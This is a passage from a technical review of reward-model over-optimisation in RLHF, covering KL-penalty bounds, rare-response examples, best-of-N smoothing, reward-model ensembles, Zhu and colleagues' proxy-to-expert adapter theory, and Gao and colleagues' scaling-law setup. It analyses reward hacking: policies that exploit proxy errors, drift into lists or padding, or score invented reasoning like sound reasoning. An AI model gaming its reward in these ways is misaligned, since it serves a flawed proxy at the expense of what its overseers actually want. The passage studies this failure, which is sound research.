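where ē_t is the average error under π_t. Responses with above-average errors gain weight and the others lose it. Adding up these changes from t = 0 to t = 1 gives w̃ − w*. Its mean square under the reference policy involves w_t². One factor of w_t turns the average under the reference policy into an average under π_t, and the other is at most W. So

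Var(w̃ − w*) ≤ (W/λ²) × (the average over t of the variance of e under π_t).

The variance of e under π_t, divided by λ, is also the rate at which ē_t increases. Its average over t is therefore λ times the total increase in average error between π* and π̃, and that increase is Cov_ref(e, w̃ − w*). A second use of Cauchy-Schwarz limits the covariance to sd(e) × sd(w̃ − w*). Dividing both sides by sd(w̃ − w*) leaves

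sd(w̃ − w*) ≤ (W/λ) × sd(e),

and sd(e) is never more than RMS(e). Keeping sd(e) would make the bound slightly sharper, because a constant offset in the proxy increases RMS(e) but does no harm.

The paper gives two limits on W. First, if both rewards lie between −B and B, then exp(r_t/λ) is at most exp(B/λ) and its average is at least exp(−B/λ), so W is at most exp(2B/λ). Second, since no probability exceeds 1, no weight can exceed the inverse of the smallest reference probability. The bound can use whichever limit is smaller.

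Both limits are finite, which is enough for a Lipschitz bound, but both are enormous for a real language model. The best PPO run on the paper's safety task used a penalty coefficient of 0.02 and gained 2.08 points of reward. The reward's range must be at least as wide as the gain, so exp(2B/λ) is at least 10^45. For the other limit, a response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a reference probability of about 10^−30, and many responses are rarer than that. The chi-squared bound depends on how far a given policy has moved, whereas W must cover the furthest that any single response's probability could move.

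### A rare response with a high proxy score

To illustrate the bound, suppose one bad response has a reference probability of 0.001, a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of +1. All other responses score 0 on both rewards, so they can count as one response. The reward error is 2 on the bad response and 0 elsewhere, which gives an RMS error of 0.063. The standard deviation of the true reward is 0.032.

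| λ | Proxy-trained policy's probability of the bad response | Loss in true reward | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.0023 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | 0.73% | 0.0072 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.13 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 0.96 | 20 |

The tighter limit on W is exp(2/λ) in the first two rows and 1/0.001 = 1,000 in the last two. At λ = 0.1, the exponential limit would give a bound of almost ten million.

True reward in this example has a range of 1, so a bound above 1 is vacuous. The bound exceeds 1 once λ falls below about 0.38, but at that point the policy still gives the bad response less than 2% of the time. A developer who relied on the bound would therefore stop lowering λ too early. At λ = 1 the bound is informative, though it is about six times the actual loss.

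A low average error gives little protection because the odds of the bad response grow like exp(1/λ) as λ shrinks. The bad response becomes more likely than all other responses combined when λ falls to about 1/log(1/p), where p is its reference probability. This threshold is 0.145 for p = 0.001 and 0.072 for p = 0.000001. Making the bad response a thousand times rarer cuts the RMS error from 0.063 to 0.002 but only halves the threshold.

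The mistake would also barely raise the reward model's training loss. If raters compare pairs of responses drawn from the reference policy, only 0.2% of the pairs contain the bad response and a different one. The faulty proxy's expected Bradley-Terry loss is therefore only 0.0009 above a perfect reward model's 0.693. A data set of 33,000 comparisons would include the bad response about 66 times at p = 0.001, perhaps enough to correct the error. At p = 0.000001, it would probably not appear at all. So a reward model can fit its data almost perfectly and still lead to a policy that loses nearly all the true reward at stake.

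Proposition 4 implies that, at any fixed λ, the loss vanishes as the RMS error goes to zero, but the error needed to guarantee a small loss shrinks exponentially with 1/λ. If the bad response has a reference probability of exp(−1/λ), the proxy-trained policy produces it about half the time, even though the RMS error is only 0.013 at λ = 0.1 and 0.00009 at λ = 0.05. The exponential in the bound is much too pessimistic in most cases, but no proof could remove it altogether without further assumptions about where the errors lie.

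### What happens as the penalty vanishes

The constant W/λ grows without limit as λ approaches zero, and at zero the map from reward to policy is discontinuous. Suppose two responses have equal true reward and equal reference probability, but the proxy reward of one is 0.01 higher. The proxy-trained policy produces that response 50.2% of the time at λ = 1, 73% at λ = 0.01 and 99.995% at λ = 0.001. With no penalty, it always produces the response with the higher proxy reward, however small the difference, so reversing the sign of the error switches which response it produces.

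Xu (2025) proves this in *The Policy Cliff* for policies that act over many steps. If m actions tie for best and the policy chooses among them at random, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can single out one of them and move the policy by (m − 1)/m in total variation. Such ties may be common in language tasks. For example, a reward for correct final answers alone scores sound and invented reasoning equally when both reach the right answer, and a tiny extra term then determines which kind the policy produces. Xu also proves that an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random, makes the map from reward to policy Lipschitz again. The KL penalty has the same effect in RLHF. If the error never exceeds δ in size, the closed-form policies for the true reward and the proxy differ by at most δ/(2λ) in total variation.

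A jump in the policy does not necessarily reduce the true reward, though. In the example with two equal responses, both choices are equally good. More generally, the value of the best policy remains Lipschitz in the reward even where the policy jumps. In Xu's setting, the Lipschitz constant is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

A similar guarantee holds for RLHF. Suppose again that the error never exceeds δ. Replacing the true reward with the proxy then changes any policy's objective, meaning its average reward minus the KL penalty, by at most δ. Since the proxy-trained policy maximizes the objective under the proxy, its objective under the true reward is within 2δ of the best possible. This holds for every λ, including zero.

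In the rare-response example δ is 2, so this guarantee is vacuous too. But it narrows down the cause to an error that is small on average and large on a few responses. A discontinuity does not harm the objective if the proxy is accurate everywhere.

### Limiting the weight by sampling

Best-of-N sampling limits W differently, because a policy that draws N responses from the reference policy and returns one of them can raise the probability of any response by at most a factor of N. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) analyses soft best-of-N, which draws N responses and picks one at random with probabilities proportional to exp(r̃/λ). As λ goes to zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-N. When λ is very large, it picks uniformly and reproduces the reference policy. With λ fixed and N growing, it approaches the closed-form policy.

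For rewards between 0 and R, the KL divergence from the reference policy is provably at most log(N / (1 + (N − 1) exp(−R/λ))). This bound never exceeds log N or R/λ, so a developer can limit how far the policy moves from the reference by adjusting either N or λ.

With N = 100, soft best-of-N returns the rare bad response 0.27% of the time at λ = 1, the same as the closed-form policy to two digits. At λ = 0.1 it does so 9.5% of the time, compared with 96% for the closed-form policy. Lowering λ further barely changes this, because a sample of 100 contains the bad response only 9.5% of the time. Ordinary best-of-N can still switch abruptly between tied responses when the proxy changes slightly, but a response that is rare under the reference policy stays rare unless N is large. At N = 1,000, ordinary best-of-N would return the bad response 63% of the time.

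Aminian and colleagues also bound regret, which they define as the gap in true reward between the best possible policy and soft best-of-N guided by the proxy. One term in their bound multiplies a measure of reward error by √(1/q), where q is the reference probability of the proxy's top-scoring response. In the rare-response example, q is 0.001 and this term is about 7.5 at λ = 1, so this bound is vacuous as well. They show that under certain conditions the bound is lower for soft best-of-N than for ordinary best-of-N, but a lower upper bound does not establish that the policy is better.

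Their experiment offers some direct evidence. They sampled answers to adversarial safety prompts from a one-billion-parameter model and used another language model's judgements as the true reward. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-N got worse at large N, and softening the choice reduced the decline. With a strong reward model, over-optimisation was not the problem, so softening had less to correct.

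### Errors that comparisons cannot reveal

The analysis so far takes the size of the reward error as given, but training on comparisons doesn't always limit it. In the construction described earlier, the responses fall into two groups, and raters never compare a response from one group with a response from the other. The reward model can therefore add M to every score in one group and subtract M from every score in the other without changing its training loss. The RMS error is then M, which can be arbitrarily large, and the bound in Proposition 4 grows with it.

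The actual loss depends on which group the offset favours. Suppose π* draws equally from the two groups, and the favoured group's average true reward under π* is lower by 1. With M = 1, the proxy-trained policy draws from that group 88% of the time at λ = 1 and 98% at λ = 0.5, giving losses of 0.38 and 0.48. If the two averages are equal, the loss is zero for every M, so a large RMS error can be harmless, even though a small one can cause a severe loss in other cases.

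Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that reward modelling needs a new approach in which raters report how strongly they prefer one response to another. This would not solve the problem in their example, because strength ratings within each group would determine the score differences within that group but not the offset between the groups. Determining the offset would require comparisons between the groups (chain-of-thought answers against direct answers, in one of the pipelines they list) or ratings on an absolute scale.

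### Averaging several reward models

Averaging several reward models can reduce the error and so limit the loss of true reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues assume that n reward models are drawn independently from some distribution, as when developers repeat the training with different random seeds, and that the average over this distribution equals the true reward for every response. They prove that the expected squared error of the ensemble's mean score is then 1/n times that of a single model. By Proposition 4, the expected loss is therefore at most a constant times n^(−1/2).

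The constant is still W/λ, so the bound starts out loose and tightens slowly. If the error in the rare-response example shrank at this rate, the bound at λ = 0.1 would fall from 20 to about 9 with five models, and to 1 only with 400 models.

The assumption that the models are right on average is the weak point, and the paper lists it as a limitation. Reward models that learn from the same comparisons, with similar networks, are likely to share some errors. If b is the error that remains after averaging over infinitely many models, then

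expected mean squared error of the ensemble = mean of b² + (independent part)/n.

Suppose that a single model's RMS error is 1 and that half of its mean squared error is shared across models. Averaging five models reduces the RMS error to 0.77, averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.71, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.707.

Experiments had pointed to this problem before the theorem appeared. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of five small reward models on preferences from a seven-billion-parameter gold reward model. The models in each ensemble had the same training data and differed only in their random seeds. In one version, the researchers mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between human raters.

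The experiments compared three ways of combining the reward models' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. For best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, all three beat a single reward model, raising final gold reward by about 30% without label noise and by up to 75% with it. With noisy labels, only the mean still led to over-optimisation, and it is the only one of the three that the theorem covers. One plausible reason is that every model in the ensemble had learned from the same wrong labels, so averaging could not cancel all the resulting errors.

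In reinforcement learning with PPO, a harder test, the two cautious methods reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. A penalty coefficient of 0.01 was enough, whereas a single reward model needed 0.2, which also reduced performance considerably. When PPO optimised the ensemble mean, disagreement among the members grew by a factor of 2.5 to 3 during training. The policy was moving towards responses on which the members' errors differed more, and the RMS error under the reference policy does not measure errors on those responses. Coste and colleagues also found little benefit from using more than four or five members.

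Their labels came from a gold reward model, so they did not include any systematic bias of human raters. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences for summaries and for helpful dialogue, as well as labelled data on factual consistency. For each task and model size, they fine-tuned five separately pretrained networks five times each, which produced 25 reward models. They could then compare ensembles whose members shared a pretrained network with ensembles whose members did not.

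The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, three billion parameters, their accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Disagreement also grew during reinforcement learning, especially at low λ. Similar accuracy on ordinary responses is evidently a poor predictor of how similar the scores will be once the policy has changed.

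More diverse ensembles did better. In best-of-n sampling with the largest models, selecting summaries with a single reward model gave an average win rate of 85.3% over the starting policy. Averaging five models with a shared pretrained network raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with separate pretraining raised it to 90%. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged these comparisons. Evaluation by a language model that was not trained on those data showed more over-optimisation in the policies trained by reinforcement learning, so the larger reward model probably shared some of the smaller models' errors.

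The clearest evidence against the unbiasedness assumption is that every member of an ensemble rewarded the same habits. In the helpfulness data, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. After training against the ensemble, around half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more text from the source. Training for factual consistency instead produced short summaries that left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction when responses differ greatly from the training data. Averaging the members' rewards cannot remove such an error, and a penalty for disagreement would not detect it.

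Much of the later work has tried to reduce the compute that ensembles need or to make them more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys several such methods, including ensembles whose members share most of one network and differ only in their last layer or in small add-on modules. It also covers methods that average the parameters of several reward models instead of their scores, and networks that route each input to specialised parts. Members that share most of a network take less compute to run, but judging by Eisenstein and colleagues' evidence, they are likely to share more errors.

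### Exact optima and trained policies

Proposition 4 compares exact optima, but the PPO and GRPO runs described earlier fell well short of their optima. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n sampling came much closer. On the same safety task, which uses the BeaverTails prompts, it gained 2.722 out of a possible 2.764. PPO was sensitive to its settings, and the worst run in the researchers' search over those settings gained only 0.92. On a summarisation task, best-of-n gained 0.385 out of a possible 0.387, and GRPO gained about 0.28.

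The near-tie between best-of-n and the limit is less informative than it looks, because the limit was estimated from 10,000 samples per prompt. As λ goes to zero, the estimate puts all its weight on the highest-scoring of those samples, which is what best-of-n returns when n is 10,000, the largest value tested. The two maximum gains would therefore nearly coincide even if the reference policy could produce much higher-scoring responses that are too rare to appear in the sample. With 10,000 samples, the estimated KL divergence also cannot exceed log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, and the estimated curve for BeaverTails stops at 9.14. The comparison is more informative at moderate divergences, where best-of-n still stayed close to the estimated limit and the two reinforcement-learning algorithms fell well below it.

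Falling short of the optimum could protect a policy from the proxy's worst errors. A reinforcement-learning run that samples tens of thousands of responses will probably never draw a one-in-a-million response, so it cannot reward that response directly. But each update changes weights that affect all responses, so a policy that learns to write lists will also write kinds of list it never sampled in training. Proposition 4 covers neither effect. The experiments on BeaverTails and summarisation do not test these effects either, because they measured each policy's gain with the same reward model that guided its training or selection.

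## Lipschitz conditions between a proxy policy and the true policy

The bounds so far limit the damage from optimising a given proxy. Zhu and colleagues study how a developer could repair that damage with a small amount of better data. In their example, student doctors supply many comparisons and experienced doctors supply a few. A model trained on both data sets together learns little more than the students' policy, because the students' comparisons far outnumber the experts'. Zhu and colleagues propose learning everything useful from the students' comparisons first and using the experts' comparisons only for what remains to be learned, with a Lipschitz condition determining how much that is.

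The proxy policy π̃ is the closed-form policy for the students' reward, and the true policy π* is the closed-form policy for the experts' reward. Both have the same reference policy and λ. We write π(x) for a policy's distribution over responses to the prompt x.

### The four conditions

In the paper's illustration, two patients in their twenties describe a recurring morning headache in different words, and a third patient has a fever, nausea and back pain. A student doctor and an expert doctor both treat the first two patients alike and the third differently. But the student blames the headaches on stress and prescribes painkillers, while the expert orders a blood test because a morning headache can be a sign of a tumour. The student groups the patients correctly despite choosing the wrong treatment.

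| Condition | Requirement | For the doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Shared level sets | π̃(x₁) = π̃(x₂) if and only if π*(x₁) = π*(x₂) | The student treats two patients alike exactly when the expert does |
| Image inclusion | Every π*(x) equals π̃(x′) for some prompt x′ | Any advice the expert gives, the student gives to somebody |
| Finite-dimensional encoding | A decoder φ maps points of a D-dimensional region V to distributions, and reaches every output of both policies | D numbers are enough to specify either doctor's advice |
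| Lipschitz map | d(π*(x₁), π*(x₂)) ≤ L × d(π̃(x₁), π̃(x₂)) | Where the student's advice to two patients is similar, so is the expert's |

For two distributions p and q over responses, d is the log-ratio distance introduced earlier:

d(p, q) = λ × the largest value of |log(p(y)/q(y))| over all responses y.

A policy's implicit reward is λ log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). For a closed-form policy, this equals the reward it maximises, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. If two policies are within distance d at a prompt, their implicit rewards there differ by at most d for every response, which is the reason for choosing this distance.

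The encoding condition also requires φ to be one-to-one, with finite Lipschitz constants in both directions. V must have D + 1 corners, so it is a line segment for D = 1 and a triangle for D = 2. Without such a condition, the outputs could vary in as many dimensions as there are possible responses, less one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of ten tokens, that is about 10^47 dimensions. Zhu and colleagues argue that few token sequences are valid sentences and that fewer still are valid medical advice. This is weak support for a small D, since distributions over a thousand sensible answers can still vary in 999 dimensions. The condition requires the distributions to vary in only a few ways from one patient to the next.

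If there are finitely many prompts, the first two conditions together require the two policies to have the same set of outputs. Shared level sets give the policies equally many distinct outputs, and image inclusion then makes the two sets identical. The expert must therefore give exactly the same distributions as the student, though possibly for different patients. For example, the conditions fail if the expert is 99% sure of some treatment and the student is never more than 90% sure of any.

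In their slides for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Zhu and colleagues reduce the four conditions to three by replacing the shared level sets condition with the Lipschitz inequality. When the student gives two patients identical advice, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero, so the expert's advice to them must be identical too. The inequality does not require the converse, so the student may now distinguish patients whom the expert treats alike. This relaxation does not weaken the result, because the proof in the December 2024 version never uses the converse.

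### Opposite policies with a constant of 1

None of this requires the student to be nearly right. Take two patients and two possible treatments:

| | Proxy policy | True policy |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| Patient 2 | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.1) |

The student recommends the wrong treatment nine times in ten. The Lipschitz condition still holds with L = 1, because the distance between the two patients' rows is λ log 9, about 2.2λ, under either policy. The other three conditions also hold. If λ = 1 and the reference policy gives the treatments equal probability, training on the proxy reward lowers the average true reward by 0.88, the same amount by which training on the true reward would raise it.

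The proxy and true rewards in this example have a correlation of −1, so the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues, which needs a positive correlation, offers no guarantee. The student is close to ideal for Zhu and colleagues' purposes, however, because knowing that its recommendations are reversed is enough to correct all of them. If a developer knew that the student was either always right or always reversed, a majority vote over three expert comparisons of the two treatments would correctly distinguish the two cases 97% of the time.

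Now take a student who makes a milder mistake:

| | Proxy policy | True policy |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.99, 0.01) |
| Patient 2 | (0.51, 0.49) | (0.01, 0.99) |

This student is merely undecided where the expert is sure. For each patient, the student's policy is about 0.5 from the expert's in total variation, compared with 0.8 in the first example. But the student's two rows are 0.0202λ apart and the expert's are 4.6λ apart, so L is at least about 227. If the student had given both patients exactly even odds, no finite L would work.

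So L depends on whether the proxy policy separates the prompts that the true policy separates, and very little on whether the proxy's answers are correct.

### The condition in terms of rewards

The closed-form solution makes it possible to write the condition with rewards instead of policies. For either reward r,

λ log π(y | x) = r(x, y) + λ log π_ref(y | x) − λ log Z(x).

Let Δ stand for a quantity at prompt x₁ minus the same quantity at x₂. The distance between π(x₁) and π(x₂) is then the largest value, over responses y, of

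|Δr(y) + λ Δlog π_ref(y) − λ Δlog Z|.

The condition requires this maximum, computed with r* and its Z, to be at most L times the same maximum computed with r̃ and its Z.

Suppose first that the reference policy has the same response distribution for both prompts, so the middle term vanishes. The last term always lies between the smallest and largest values of Δr, so the distance is at least half the spread of Δr (its largest value minus its smallest) and at most the whole spread. The spread of Δr for the true reward is therefore at most 2L times its spread for the proxy. This restricts how rewards change from prompt to prompt, but it doesn't limit the reward error or how sharply either reward changes between two responses to the same prompt. The condition therefore doesn't guarantee the smoothness that the transport bound assumes or the small RMS error that makes Proposition 4 useful.

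When the reference policy does distinguish the prompts, its term appears on both sides of the condition and can dominate the other terms. As λ grows, the ratio of the two distances approaches 1 for any such pair of prompts, regardless of the student's and the expert's judgments. A heavy KL penalty makes the condition easy to meet, but only because it keeps both policies so close to the reference policy that neither kind of data can change them much.

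Rare responses can have the same effect at any λ. The example of the undecided student could include a third response, a string of gibberish that both policies produce with probability 10^−20 for patient 1 and 10^−30 for patient 2, because the reference policy does. The log-ratio for the gibberish would be 23, larger than any other in the example. Both distances would then be 23λ, and L would fall from 227 to 1, even though nothing about the medicine had changed. Such responses are very common among long texts, so a small measured L could reflect how the reference policy handles nonsense. Ignoring responses below some probability would avoid this, but the result would no longer be the distance used in the theorems.

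### From the conditions to an adapter

Theorem 3 in the paper turns the conditions into an architecture. An encoder τ reads the prompt and outputs D + 1 weights, none negative, that sum to one. A linear layer Θ mixes the corners of V in those proportions, which gives a point in V. The decoder φ turns this point into a distribution over responses. Under the four conditions, these parts can express the proxy policy exactly, and one more part, an adapter a between the encoder and the linear layer, is enough to express the true policy:

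π̃(x) = φ(Θ τ(x))

π*(x) = φ(Θ a(τ(x))).

The adapter replaces one set of weights with another, so it never handles text. In the example of the reversed student, D is 1, V is the segment from 0.1 to 0.9, and the decoder turns a number v into the distribution (v, 1 − v). With the corners ordered as 0.9 and 0.1, the encoder gives patient 1 the weights (1, 0) and patient 2 the weights (0, 1). The adapter swaps the two weights.

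We can show that an adapter exists by constructing one. It decodes a point in V into a distribution that the student gives to some patient, replaces it with the expert's distribution for that patient, and encodes the result back into V. Any patient with that student distribution will do, because the expert also treats alike any patients whom the student treats alike. Image inclusion guarantees that the expert's distribution lies within the range that the student's data cover. Each step is Lipschitz, so the adapter's constant is at most the product of L and the constants of φ and its inverse. The linear layer can add a further factor. Even when L is 1, the adapter can therefore still need to be steep if the decoder stretches some parts of V much more than others.

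Training has two stages, both of which use direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO skips the reward model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons by putting the policy's implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry loss. The first stage fits the encoder, linear layer and decoder to the students' comparisons. The second stage freezes all three, inserts the adapter, and fits it to the experts' comparisons. Zhu and colleagues accept that learning from both data sets at once might be more efficient, but they separate the stages so that they can count the expert comparisons on their own.

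A small D is hard to achieve with real text because the decoder never sees the prompt, only D numbers derived from it. An ordinary language model can look back at the question while it writes and copy a patient's weight or the name of a drug. Here those details have to pass through the D numbers, so D must be large enough to carry everything in the question that either doctor's answer would reflect, including the language it is in.

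### How many expert comparisons are enough

Theorem 5 gives a number of expert comparisons that suffices for stage two. Let K be the adapter's Lipschitz constant, and let S be the product of the constants of the linear layer and the decoder. Up to a constant factor and a smaller term for the desired confidence, the number is

(D/ε²) × (96 S K √D / ε)^D × log(96 S √D / ε).

With this many comparisons, there is a high probability that every permitted adapter's average loss on the sample is within the tolerance ε of its expected loss on new comparisons. The adapter with the lowest loss on the sample then has an expected loss within 2ε of the lowest that any permitted adapter can achieve.

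The proof counts distinguishable adapters. It divides the space of codes into cells small enough that an adapter with constant K changes little within each one. The cells must be about ε/(SK) wide, so their number is proportional to (SK/ε)^D. Choosing one of finitely many outputs for each cell gives a finite list of candidates, and every permitted adapter is close to one of them. Nearby adapters have similar losses because the loss changes by at most twice the log-ratio distance between two policies. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sample average strays far from its expected value, applies to each candidate separately. Adding up the candidates' chances of a misleading sample gives the theorem, in which the number of cells is the dominant factor.

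K appears only in the factor raised to the power D, so doubling K multiplies the leading term by 2^D. Geometrically, each cell must be half as wide in each of the D directions when K doubles. The table uses ε = 0.1 and S = 1.

| D | Leading term at K = 1 | Leading term at K = 2 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 660,000 | 1.3 million | 2 times |
| 2 | 2.7 billion | 11 billion | 4 times |
| 5 | 1.7 × 10^20 | 5.6 × 10^21 | 32 times |
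| 10 | 5.3 × 10^38 | 5.5 × 10^41 | 1,024 times |

A tolerance of 0.1 is not strict, since random guessing gives a loss of 0.69. Even the top row requires twenty times as many comparisons as InstructGPT had prompts for its whole reward model, and they must come from experts, who are supposed to be scarce.

For comparison, Theorem 6 covers a learner who has only expert data and no help from students. It assumes that the true policy is Lipschitz in a general-purpose embedding of the prompt with D′ dimensions, and it gives a number of the same form:

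(D′/ε²) × (48 S K E √D′ / ε)^D′ × log(48 S K E √D′ / ε),

where E is a constant that depends on the embedding. Since D′ is much larger than D, this number is vastly larger than the first one. The lay summary that Zhu and colleagues wrote for the conference describes the conditions as ones under which proxy data can reliably reduce the amount of expert data needed.

The two theorems don't prove that proxy data reduces the number of expert comparisons a learner needs. The paper writes both results with the symbol Ω, which usually marks a lower bound, and introduces them with the words "we need", but each proof shows only that so many comparisons are enough. The number is larger for the learner without proxy data, but that learner may still succeed with fewer comparisons than either theorem gives. Proving a saving would require showing that no method without proxy data can succeed with fewer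 than some number of expert comparisons, and that this number exceeds the one in Theorem 5.

The bound in Theorem 6 is certainly far above the number of samples real learners need. With a 768-dimensional embedding and S, K and E all set to 1, its leading term at ε = 0.1 has more than 3,000 digits. Developers train useful reward models on tens of thousands of comparisons. Real preferences evidently have structure that the theorem does not account for, and a learner without proxy data can use that structure too.

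The product SK appears in both formulas, but it limits how fast the output changes with the learned code in Theorem 5 and with the general-purpose embedding in Theorem 6. A true policy may be smoother in one of these representations than in the other. A larger constant for the general-purpose embedding would favour the two-stage method, but the theorem uses the same value for both.

The method could still plausibly reduce the amount of expert data needed. If the true policy could be any Lipschitz function of hundreds of variables, every learner would, in the worst case, need a number of samples exponential in the number of variables. Knowing that only a few combinations of those variables matter would remove most of that requirement. This is a good reason to try the method, but it doesn't prove that the method reduces the expert data needed.

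The guarantee also applies to the preference loss, not the true reward. In the earlier example of a rare bad response, a policy that gave the bad response 96% of the time had an expected loss only 0.0009 above the minimum. To rule out such a policy, 2ε would have to be below 0.0009. Even at D = 1, the leading term would then be about twenty million times its value at ε = 0.1.

### If stage one is not exact

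Theorem 5 assumes that stage one has found the encoder, linear layer and decoder exactly. Zhu and colleagues argue that this is a reasonable approximation when the students' data set is much larger than the experts'. The accuracy of the approximation depends on L, for the same reason that the amount of expert data does.

With λ = 1 and a reference policy that is indifferent between the treatments, the undecided students in the earlier example prefer the first treatment 50% of the time for patients like patient 1 and 51% of the time for patients like patient 2. Detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance and 80% power takes about 39,000 comparisons for each kind of patient. At λ = 0.1, the same two policies would correspond to preferences of 50% and 50.1%, and detection would take about four million comparisons for each kind. If an expert made the comparisons, a handful would be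 enough to detect the difference.

If stage one misses the difference, the encoder gives both kinds of patient the same code, and no adapter can separate them, however many expert comparisons stage two has. Even an error of one percentage point in the student's estimated preference puts patient 1 where patient 2 belongs, and the adapter turns that into a 99% chance of the wrong treatment. The adapter can magnify an error in the code by a factor of up to K. A complete theorem would add this error to the bound and show how many student comparisons are needed to keep it small, probably many more when K is large.

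Developers could reduce the problem by also adjusting the encoder in stage two. But the count in Theorem 5 depends on freezing the encoder, and without freezing it, they would again need expert data for part of the task that the method assigns to the students.

### Which raters would qualify

Zhu and colleagues offer their conditions as a guide to choosing raters, and argue informally for using student doctors. Students have learned which details of a patient's question matter, so they should sort patients as experts do. They know the core concepts of medicine, so they could in principle express any valid advice, even if they give it to the wrong patient.

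The headache example casts doubt on the first claim. The expert orders a blood test because the headaches come in the morning, a clue that the paper says the student fails to recognise. If a fourth patient, similar in age and occupation, had headaches in the afternoon, the student would still blame stress, but the expert would not order the test. The prompts for this patient and a patient with morning headaches would then have the same proxy output but different true outputs, which violates the condition for every L. The original example avoids this problem only because both of its headache patients have the same kind of headache.

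The condition allows for a student who notices that morning headaches are different and then does the wrong thing about them, but not for one who misses the difference. Missing a distinction is a typical beginner's mistake, so this seems to me to be the main weakness of the proposal's medical motivation.

A developer could use this to test candidate raters by collecting pairs of cases that experts treat differently and seeing whether the raters also treat them differently, even if wrongly. The test needs few expert answers and checks for the failure that stage two cannot repair.

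Zhu and colleagues argue for the Lipschitz condition with a dosage example, in which they consider the condition satisfied if the student prescribes a dose close to the expert's. But a close dose is neither sufficient nor necessary for the condition to hold. A student who prescribes 5 mg to everybody is always within 1 mg of an expert who prescribes between 4 and 6 mg depending on the patient, yet violates the condition for every L. The log-ratio distance also ignores the numbers in the responses, so moving probability from "5 mg" to "6 mg" counts as much as moving it from "5 mg" to "50 mg".

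Their second argument fits the condition better. They consider the condition satisfied if the student changes a prescription much as the expert does when, for example, the patient's health improves. This compares changes between prompts, as the inequality does, and allows the student to start from the wrong dose.

Zhu and colleagues exclude crowdworkers, such as those on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and groups that may include adversarial raters. Neither exclusion follows directly from the inequality. Suppose experts prefer the first treatment 90% of the time for patient 1 and 10% of the time for patient 2, λ is 1, and the reference policy assigns the treatments equal probability. Suppose also that some proxy raters deliberately reverse the experts' preferences and the rest share them.

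| Share of raters who reverse | Proxy preference for the first treatment, patient 1 and patient 2 | L for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% and 10% | 1 |
| 25% | 70% and 30% | 2.6 |
| 40% | 58% and 42% | 6.8 |
| 49% | 50.8% and 49.2% | 69 |
| 50% | 50% and 50% | None |
| 75% | 30% and 70% | 2.6 |
| 100% | 10% and 90% | 1 |

An evenly split group is the worst case, because its members cancel each other out and the two patients become indistinguishable. A group of only adversaries does as well as a group of experts. This is not limited to two responses. If the proxy reward is the negative of the true reward, and the reference policy treats two prompts identically, the spread argument above limits L to 2 for that pair. Only adversaries who act inconsistently, or who deliberately blur particular distinctions, would violate the inequality.

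Careless crowdworkers are also less of a problem than the exclusion suggests. If 80% of them guess at random and the rest agree with the experts, the preferences are 58% and 42%, and L is again 6.8. Image inclusion fails here because such a group never expresses a 90% preference for anything. The better reason to exclude untrained raters is that they may all overlook the same medical detail, and adding more of them would not recover that detail.

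### An example that satisfies the conditions by design

The December 2024 version of the paper contains no experiments, though according to its conclusion an empirical evaluation is in progress. The ICML slides by Zhu and colleagues include an example under the heading of a real-world application. Each prompt is a vector of five normally distributed numbers, and there are three possible responses. The true policy reduces each prompt to one number and converts that number into three probabilities, so D is 1. The proxy policy divides the true policy's log-probabilities by a temperature of 5, which weakens every preference.

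This construction satisfies the Lipschitz condition automatically. Dividing by 5 shrinks the spread of the differences between two prompts fivefold, so by the same argument as before, L is at most 10, even after rescaling the probabilities to sum to one. The proxy distinguishes every pair of prompts that the true policy does and ranks responses in the same order, but with less confidence. Synthetic policies like these can test whether the two-stage method works when its assumptions hold, but not whether human raters meet those assumptions.

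Even in this favorable case, image inclusion can hold yet help little in training. Suppose that the scores of the three responses are proportional to a single number z, which has a standard normal distribution. The true policy's output at z = 1 is then the proxy policy's output at z = 5. About a third of prompts have |z| > 1. The proxy produces the true policy's output distributions for those prompts only when |z| > 5, which happens for fewer than one prompt in a million. A decoder fitted to the proxy's data would therefore have to extrapolate to represent the true policy on about a third of prompts.

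## Measured over-optimisation set against the bounds

Measuring over-optimisation with human raters is expensive because the effects are small, so each point on a curve takes many judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by replacing the raters with a reward model. Most later experiments copy their design, and their curves are the obvious ones to compare with the bounds.

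### The founding experiment

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward model. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred, and held back 10% of the pairs for testing. On the rest, they trained proxy reward models with between three million and three billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by PPO, and scored the responses with both that proxy and the gold model. The main PPO runs had no KL penalty. Gold scores are scaled so that the starting policy averages 0 and the standard deviation is 1.

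Proxy reward kept rising, while gold reward rose, levelled off and fell. Writing d for √KL, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold gain with two formulas:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

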